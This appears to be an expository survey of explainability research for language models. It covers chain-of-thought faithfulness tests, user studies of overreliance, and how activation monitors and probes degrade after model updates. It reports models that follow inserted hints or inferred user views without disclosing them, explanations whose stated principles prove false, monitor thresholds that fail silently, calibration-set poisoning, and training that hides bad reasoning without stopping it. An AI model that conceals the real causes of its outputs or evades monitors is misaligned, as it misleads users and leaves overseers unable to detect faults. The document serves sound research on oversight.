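An explanation of what a model learned should change if random numbers replace the model's trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this on heat maps for image classifiers. They randomised the weights, starting at the output and working backwards, and recomputed the maps. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture, and had looked convincing because objects have edges.

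A heat map for text could fail in the same way if it always highlighted rare words and proper nouns, though it would look sensible on most applications. Failing the check is nearly decisive evidence that a method does not show what the model learned. A method that passes may still highlight the wrong words, because the check shows only that the map depends on the weights somehow.

This check requires access to the model's weights. A firm that has only an API can at least use a deletion test to see whether its heat map does better than one that highlights the rarest words.

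### Inserted hints

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model the same question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is the percentage of switches where the chain of thought mentions the hint. If a model switches on 100 of 500 questions and mentions the hint in 70 of those 100, it scores 70 percent, and the other 400 questions don't count.

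Turpin and colleagues established the design in 2023 by putting biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. Models followed the bias but gave other reasons for their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

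Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard exams. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

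The overall rate depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) rescored the same 10,276 chains with a keyword search backed by a panel of three language models, and the rate rose to 82.6 percent.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
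| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the Sonnet judge assesses whether the chain relied on the professor. In 883 cases the keyword search accepted a chain that the judge rejected, and in only two cases did the reverse happen. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other. A published acknowledgement rate therefore means very little unless the judge and its instructions are also reported.

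Chance can also inflate the count of switches to the hinted answer. When a model changes its answer at random on a four-option question, it will pick the hinted option about a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using wrong hints and open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. A model is unlikely to give one particular wrong answer to an open-ended question by chance.

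Readers learn much less from the final answer than from the chain. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains and 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the chains and none of the answers mentioned the hint. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The omission still matters to recruiters, who see only the answer.

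### Hints that arrive in documents

A professor's opinion in the user's message is an unusually obvious cause. The staffing firm's model takes its cues from documents, as do most systems that read email or search files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built 5,000 prompts from which the model could learn the user's leaning on some issue, such as liberal or conservative politics. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

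The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views, a stricter test than whether it mentioned them. For all 15 models, it recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when the model had to infer the views. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

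The absolute rates are hard to interpret because each issue had only two sides. Between 43 and 58 percent of answers took the user's side, but many of these may have matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case the chain had no influence to disclose. Coincidence explains the gap less easily, because the cue's wording was identical in both places. Tests that put the hint in the user's message probably overstate how much a chain reveals about a system that works from documents.

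### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests fail to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. No text can list every influence on a model's answer, and a chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe reasoning the model used.

They ran two other tests on chains from three small models that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the chains in many settings, and for up to 60 percent in one. In the other, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

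These results show that the chains affected the output, but not that they included the information a reader needed. In the earlier case, where a man's name led the model to mention his captaincy, replacing the chain with dots would change the output, so the chain would pass this test even though it leaves out the name.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor reached about 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but some of it comes simply from sampling more chains. If each chain had an independent 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81 percent of the time, but a recruiter who read only one chain would still have a 10 percent chance of seeing it mentioned.

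The objection does succeed against the stronger conclusion that chains which fail hint tests are useless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its experiments suggest that a chain might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. But when a programme must explain a particular output to a particular applicant, leaving out the decisive cause is a serious fault, whether or not it is called unfaithfulness.

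Simply pushing models to mention hints more would be a mistake, because it can raise their scores while making their explanations worse. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) raises this problem with steering, which can make a model acknowledge a hint that played no part in its answer.

### Which reasoning steps matter

A hint test gives one verdict for a whole chain. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step. They cut a chain off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

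A(*s*, *a*) = p(original answer | *s*, *a*) − p(original answer | *s*)

where *s* is the text so far and *a* is the step. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer didn't move. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step exposed a wrong sign, and the probability jumped from about 52 to 94 percent. The two sentences look equally important on the page.

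Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. With 50 samples, an estimate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so they looked for lasting shifts across many steps instead of relying on single differences. In one set of mathematics solutions by a small Qwen model, 1.8 percent of steps counted as consequential.

They then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. The best one did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Models they trained for the task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5 percent of steps these models rated most important, 55 to 60 percent were consequential. On solutions that ended in a right answer, the figure was 8 to 16 percent, although about 72 percent was achievable.

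The near-perfect legibility scores in the previous section are compatible with this, because people may be able to follow every step of a chain without knowing which steps determined the answer. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models or to summaries.

Advantage can miss steps that the answer depends on, because every resampled continuation contains fresh reasoning. If the model would have written the same step anyway in other words, that step scores near zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any starting point. A low score therefore means only that the step, at that point, made little or no difference to the model's likely answer, and the model may still have needed the reasoning.

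They also combined the measure with an inserted hint. The model judged 100 personal anecdotes whose writers were widely agreed to have behaved badly. Without a hint, 58 percent of its chains contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not at fault, the model nearly always agreed, and only 15 percent of the chains contained such a step. In the rest, no step affected the answer, including any that mentioned the hint. A chain can therefore pass the hint test by acknowledging the hint even when its steps have little or no effect on the answer.

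### Predicting the model's answers

A true explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output from the input and the explanation, which is easy if the explanation reveals the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also gets the original output and predicts how the model will respond to a changed input.

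Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the counterfactual version on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They were partly responding to a worry that hint tests would stop working as models stopped falling for hints, and they quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The worry about hint tests may be premature, because the 12 models Young tested, some released in 2026, still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 percent of hinted runs, depending on the model.

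Their questions came from real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For each question they found a similar case in the same dataset that differed in at most two respects. This avoids the problem with deletion tests, because every input describes a realistic case. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation for the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

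gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain is the share of errors removed, 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Any sensible paragraph about heart disease might help a predictor, but the extra help from a model's own explanation suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria.

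But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and its stated principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so the reasonable-sounding principle was false.

Results are worse on open-ended prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and odd behaviour on such prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors before the models were trained to explain themselves. After that training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations named specific changes that would supposedly alter the output, and these claims were often wrong. Summarising an application is closer to this setting than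 to a yes-or-no question about a patient, so the staffing firm shouldn't assume that it would get gains like those Mayne and colleagues found.

An explanation, like a surrogate model, can predict well for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model explains an answer with "because he was captain" but actually relied on the person's gender. To detect this, the test set has to include women who were captains and men who weren't. Most large studies need thousands of predictions, so they use language models to read the explanations and make them, but a person may draw different conclusions from the same text.

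### Planted answers and benchmarks

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a model whose correct explanation they already know. The staffing firm could train a copy of an open model to write "driven" whenever an application mentions rowing, confirm that it does so, and check whether a heat map highlights rowing most strongly. The hidden instructions in the ContextCite experiments and the paired models in the work on influence functions also provided a known answer against which to check explanations. Audits of models with planted objectives use the same method to test whole teams of investigators.

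A method that misses a strong, deliberately planted rule probably won't find a weak one that arose naturally. A method that finds the planted rule may still miss natural ones, because a planted rule is usually simpler and stronger than a skew of a few percentage points that arose from training on billions of documents.

Three benchmarks from 2025 compare methods for studying a model's internals on common tasks. *MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, has two parts. The first tests whether a method can find the small set of connections that carries out a task such as arithmetic. Methods that estimate the effect of each connection from gradients did well. The second tests whether a method can find where the model holds a particular intermediate result, by swapping that result for another and observing the output. A method trained with labelled examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders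 were no better than the model's neurons.

*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Developers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations with few active features, but improvements on that measure didn't reliably make the autoencoders more useful in practice.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues tested how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they steer a model towards it. For steering, prompting the model worked better than every method that changes activations. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

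Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite these results, since a list of unexpected features may suggest a cause that nobody had thought to label. But the results show that elaborate methods often perform worse than simple ones when the two are compared. The original rankings predate natural language autoencoders and the recent work on neurons, so they are a poor guide to which current method is best.

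### What to record

A faithfulness score depends on the test, the judge and the model as much as on the explanation, and the model's effect is easy to underestimate. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains of thought and rated them for legibility and coverage on a combined scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. On a broader exam, it fell only from 3.96 to 3.87 over the same 200 steps. A score reported without the exact model version and test would have hidden both the change during training and the difference between the two sets of questions.

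For the staffing firm, a usable entry could be as short as this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Delete the five highest-ranked phrases from each of 400 applications and measure the fall in the probability of "driven" |
| Model version | Supplier's dated model name, the firm's prompt version and the filter settings |
| Score | Average fall of 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.25 |
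| Trivial baseline | Delete five random phrases of the same length: average fall of 0.18 |

If a language model does the judging, as in the hint tests, the entry also needs that model's version and instructions. The engineer can see from the last row that the heat map did barely better than picking phrases at random, and so has no good reason to change the prompt based on the map. Without that row, the fall of 0.21 would look like evidence that the heat map works.

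## Testing whether an explanation helps people

A heat map may accurately show why a model wrote "driven" and still not help recruiters, who may ignore it, misread it or trust every summary more because of it. Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, so they can't detect these problems. To find them, researchers have to give the explanation to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups do.

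### Four outcomes that studies often mix

| Outcome | What it would mean for the recruiters | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | They find the explanation satisfying and say they trust the tool | Questionnaire ratings |
| Understanding | They know what affects a summary | Predicting how a change to the application would alter it |
| Appropriate reliance | They accept accurate summaries and reject inaccurate ones | How often they follow right and wrong advice |
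| Better decisions | They invite better applicants | Accuracy of the final decision, and time taken |

An explanation's success on one outcome is weak evidence of its success on another. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies, found that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, but often measure reliance by watching what they do. Trust and reliance can diverge. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in a model's answer to evidence from research papers. The 26 participants reported 0.44 standard deviations less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly.

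An explanation can also improve people's understanding without improving their decisions. *ReTrace* (2025) turned models' written reasoning into diagrams, which helped participants see how the reasoning was organised. They judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain text, 16 with one kind of diagram and 17 with the other. The questions were too easy to leave much room for improvement.

Ratings of trust may not reflect the explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of thought, some with errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who reported more trust tended to detect fewer errors.

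### How an explanation can make decisions worse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recruiters check 100 summaries for accuracy, and that 80 are accurate.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries accepted | 76 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Inaccurate summaries accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All summaries accepted | 84 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 88 | 82 |

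The recruiters now accept more summaries, which the firm might take as a sign that the explanations work. But they make six more mistakes. Researchers call the share of wrong outputs that people accept overreliance, and here it has doubled from 40 to 80 percent. In general,

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

where *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *a* is the share of right outputs that people accept and *b* is overreliance. The formula assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong output decides correctly, as in a yes-or-no task.

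The same explanations would improve accuracy if the model were right more than about 94 percent of the time, because the recruiters would have fewer wrong summaries to accept. But the recruiters would then be even more accurate if they accepted every summary without reading it.

### The first large experiments

The possibility that people were simply copying the AI system more often undermined much of the early evidence for explanations. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time. With an AI system that gave explanations, they reached 75 percent, but the system alone reached 87 percent. Anything that increased copying would therefore have looked helpful.

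In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. In their experiments, 1,626 people either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

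On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system alone 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent, more than either alone. Adding explanations, in the form of highlights for the recommended answer, gave 88 percent, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. They helped when the system was right, but on the beer reviews and the admission test they made decisions worse when it was wrong. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of work by people and AI together, now compares their joint performance with that of the person alone and with that of whichever does better alone.

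Language models made the problem worse because they can write a fluent argument for nearly anything. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge difficult claims based on Wikipedia. They divided the participants into five groups of 16 and gave each group different help. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims, and the researchers separated the results by whether the verdict was right.

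| Help given | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74 percent) as with passages (73 percent), and they took one minute per claim instead of 2.5. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. Showing both sides reduced overreliance but lowered accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT had right. Each group had only 16 people, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The model was GPT-3.5. A current model would presumably be wrong less often, though its wrong explanations might be harder to spot.

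### When explanations made errors easier to spot

Both experiments are discouraging, but neither gave people an easy way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they gain from being right. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

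Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. An AI system picked one of four exits and was right 80 percent of the time, and its explanation was the highlighted path to that exit. When the system was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. Among 340 participants, the highlights had no detectable effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares wide. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", did not help, because people still had to trace them through the maze.

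In a follow-up, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts.

If an AI picks an exit from a maze and shows the path to it, a person can follow the path to check the answer. Few explanations of generated text allow this kind of check. If an AI describes a job applicant as driven, and a heat map highlights the word "captain" in the application, the recruiter still can't tell whether the description is right. The closest equivalents for text are a source that the reader can open, or a contradiction that shows something is wrong.

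*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both. The study gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last two columns below, calculated from the published results, show what overall accuracy would be if people behaved the same way and Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90 percent of the time.

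| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Overall, Theta 50% right | Overall, Theta 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The best display therefore depends on how often the model errs and how much harm its errors do. A firm that mainly wants to avoid acting on false statements should prefer sources alone, even if people get a few more questions wrong overall.

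The benefit of sources is probably smaller in practice. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, unlike many citations in the audits described earlier, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole gap.

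People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with it 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the explanation had no contradiction. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. But Si and colleagues also found that when people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. Training a model to write smoother explanations could therefore remove contradictions, which are one of the few warnings that readers notice.

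Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations, at least to some extent, as accounts of how it had reached its answers, although the explanations were only arguments that the answers were correct.

### What recruiters and radiologists did

Sources can't help with a fact that only the user knows. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and paid them a small amount for each correct decision. Participants decided on each candidate alone, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a personality rating, as if from an interview, and the researchers told them the model didn't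 have it.

Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the model on 77.3 percent of the later candidates, compared with 81.3 percent for those who saw a short version of its reasoning and 81.7 percent for those who saw a long one. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but only 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of this difference may be harmless, because reasoning slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates and so left less room for improvement on the next 20. The higher agreement is more worrying, since participants knew that the model lacked an important fact.

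The most favourable recent result comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer with little or no explanation.

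However, GPT-4 itself was right on 80 percent of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 75 percent when it gave the short answer, so some of the gain may come from more accurate advice. The written reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where all formats were right or all were wrong. That comparison also excludes the cases where the format could matter most.

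The step-by-step reasoning at least didn't increase overreliance. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31 percent with the short answer. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong first choice 80 percent of the time, so the list apparently didn't encourage doubt. These percentages come from few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

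Expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A deployed system might have a very different error rate, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary practice.

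The average benefit of explanations across tasks is modest. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined studies of classification tasks and found that people performed better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason. A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found only small gains over AI advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. Neither analysis found that the type of explanation mattered much. This is consistent with the maze experiments, where the same highlights helped only when the task was hard enough.

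### Use over weeks and months

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a few studies that followed people for longer. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system although they recognised its imperfections. Some chess players who used AI feedback improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with it. Such studies track trust, reliance or performance, but don't establish whether people remain able to judge without the system.

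Feedback probably matters a great deal. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right. On the book reviews, where people could easily see the system's mistakes, explanations improved participants' accuracy when the system was wrong, and the researchers suspect that participants had learned to rely on it less. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, because they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Months of use could therefore make them more comfortable with the summaries without making them better at catching errors. The firm could check this by occasionally including summaries with known errors in a training exercise and recording how many the recruiters accept.

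### Auditors and engineers as users

Engineers use explanations to find faults, so a useful test measures how many real faults they find, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. There is little evidence of this kind. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested a tool that makes analyses of a model's components easier to read, but its user study relied on participants' own ratings after short sessions. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations misled even data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

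Researchers have tested interpretability tools more directly in auditing games, where an investigator looks for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. As *Would this change your answer?* explains, a tool's score is how much it helps an auditing agent, typically another AI model. A good score may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally, or to human investigators, since an AI agent can read thousands of feature labels without getting tired.

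*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes a more suitable measure for people, which is whether they can find the step where a model's reasoning went wrong. The staffing firm's supplier could run a similar test by planting five faults in a model and giving the tool to half of its engineers. Suppose engineers without the tool find two faults and raise one false alarm on average, while those with it find three faults and raise six false alarms. The tool helps each engineer find one more fault, but if each false alarm takes a day to rule out, it also adds five days of work.

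## Why explanations go out of date

An explanation describes one version of a system working on one kind of input. It can stop being true or useful for four reasons:

- The inputs change. The staffing firm fitted its gender probe to application letters, and a job site now sends it CVs in bullet points.
- The model changes. The supplier releases a new checkpoint, one saved version of the model, and the old probe no longer fits its activations.
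- The explanation becomes a training target. The developer rewards explanations that look good, and the model learns to produce them without changing its behaviour.
- The model writes down less of its reasoning, because the developer has changed its architecture or training.

None of these changes has to cause an error message. Suppose a system receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and a detector catches 900 of those. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, which makes 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

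900 / (900 + 999) ≈ 47 percent

If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 percent, the share becomes

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 percent

The detector still catches 90 percent of the harmful requests, so a test on known harmful requests would not reveal a problem. But staff now have almost six times as many alarms to review, and will probably check each one less carefully. If the detector instead starts missing more harmful requests, the change is even harder to notice, because there are fewer alarms and the system looks safer.

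### New inputs

Distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system receives, compared with those used to build or test it. It can make a detector's alarms less reliable even if the detector works exactly as before. For example, harmful requests may become rarer. If only 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, only about 8 percent of its alarms are right.

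The text a probe reads can also change. A probe picks up whatever separated the two groups in its training examples, which may include length or layout. If applications changed from letters to bullet points, all their scores could rise, and the old threshold would then be too low. Google had a related problem when its Gemini probes had to handle very long prompts.

A detector's threshold can become unreliable before its ranking does. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues on harmfulness scores computed from a model's internals. They found that as the inputs shifted, decisions at a fixed threshold could deteriorate more than the scores' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

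Some probes still work well on new inputs. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), the prompt paired eight nouns with eight tasks and then asked which task belonged to one of the nouns. When a model gave the wrong task, a probe could sometimes still find the right one in its activations, so disagreement between the probe and the answer suggested an error. On six models, this signal still detected errors better than the model's confidence did after the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of it. When they combined two changes, it was still better on five of the six. The task is artificial, though, and the researchers measured only how well the signal ranked answers, so a fixed threshold might have done worse.

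### A new checkpoint

When further training moves the direction that represents gender in a model's activations, a probe with fixed coefficients still produces a number, but it measures gender less accurately. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders have the same weakness, because developers fit them to one checkpoint's activations. Developers can rerun an attribution method on the new model, but conclusions from the old heat maps may no longer hold.

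Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing, did little harm, with AUC falling by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of those tests. AUC fell that much in 43 percent of tests after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and in 54 percent when the fine-tuned model was also quantised. Probes for personal information had drops this large in 57 percent of all tests, compared with 8 percent for probes related to refusals. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box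 Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ordinary probes degraded after fine-tuning on refusals but not after quantisation alone.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. The mapping repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, although recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair.

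Larger changes to a model don't always break a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on base models, which have had only the first stage of training, also worked on models distilled from them. Whether a probe transfers also depends on where it reads the activations. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship lost little accuracy between base and final checkpoints when they read activations at the words of the text, but transferred only partly when they read them at the last position before the answer.

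Most of these measurements are of probes, and there is less direct evidence on features. However, Duan cites earlier work in which compressing a model damaged its features even though the model still predicted text about as well as before.

AUC can also miss the kind of failure in the million-request example. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If an update adds 1 to every prompt's score, harmful or harmless, the same threshold flags about 9 percent of the harmless prompts. The AUC doesn't change, because the scores stay in the same order.

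Shire and Kim looked for this in 18 tests on 16 updates of public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the update from Mistral-7B's base model to its assistant version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so every probe would have counted as healthy under Duan's criteria.

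The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's assistant had the opposite effect. The probe raised about 95 percent fewer false alarms, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74 to 37 percent.

False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, which mostly covered the large change from a base model to an assistant. In the second group, which mostly covered later updates, they at least doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other six. The second group used different prompt formats, so the size of the update may not explain the whole difference.

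The repair takes little work for anyone with access to the activations. The deployer keeps 1,000 harmless prompts, runs them through the new model and moves the threshold until the probe flags 1 percent of them again. In the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 4 percent of its target. The stored prompts need protection, because an attacker who replaced 1 percent of them with well-chosen harmful ones could reduce the share of harmful prompts the probe caught to less than 2 percent.

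A deployer also has to know that an update has happened. If the staffing firm's supplier changes the model but keeps the product name, the firm may not know.

### Explanations as training targets

A developer who can score an explanation can also train a model to raise the score. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Anwar and colleagues, found that penalising a model for bad reasoning in its chain of thought can make the bad behaviour less visible in the chain without stopping it.

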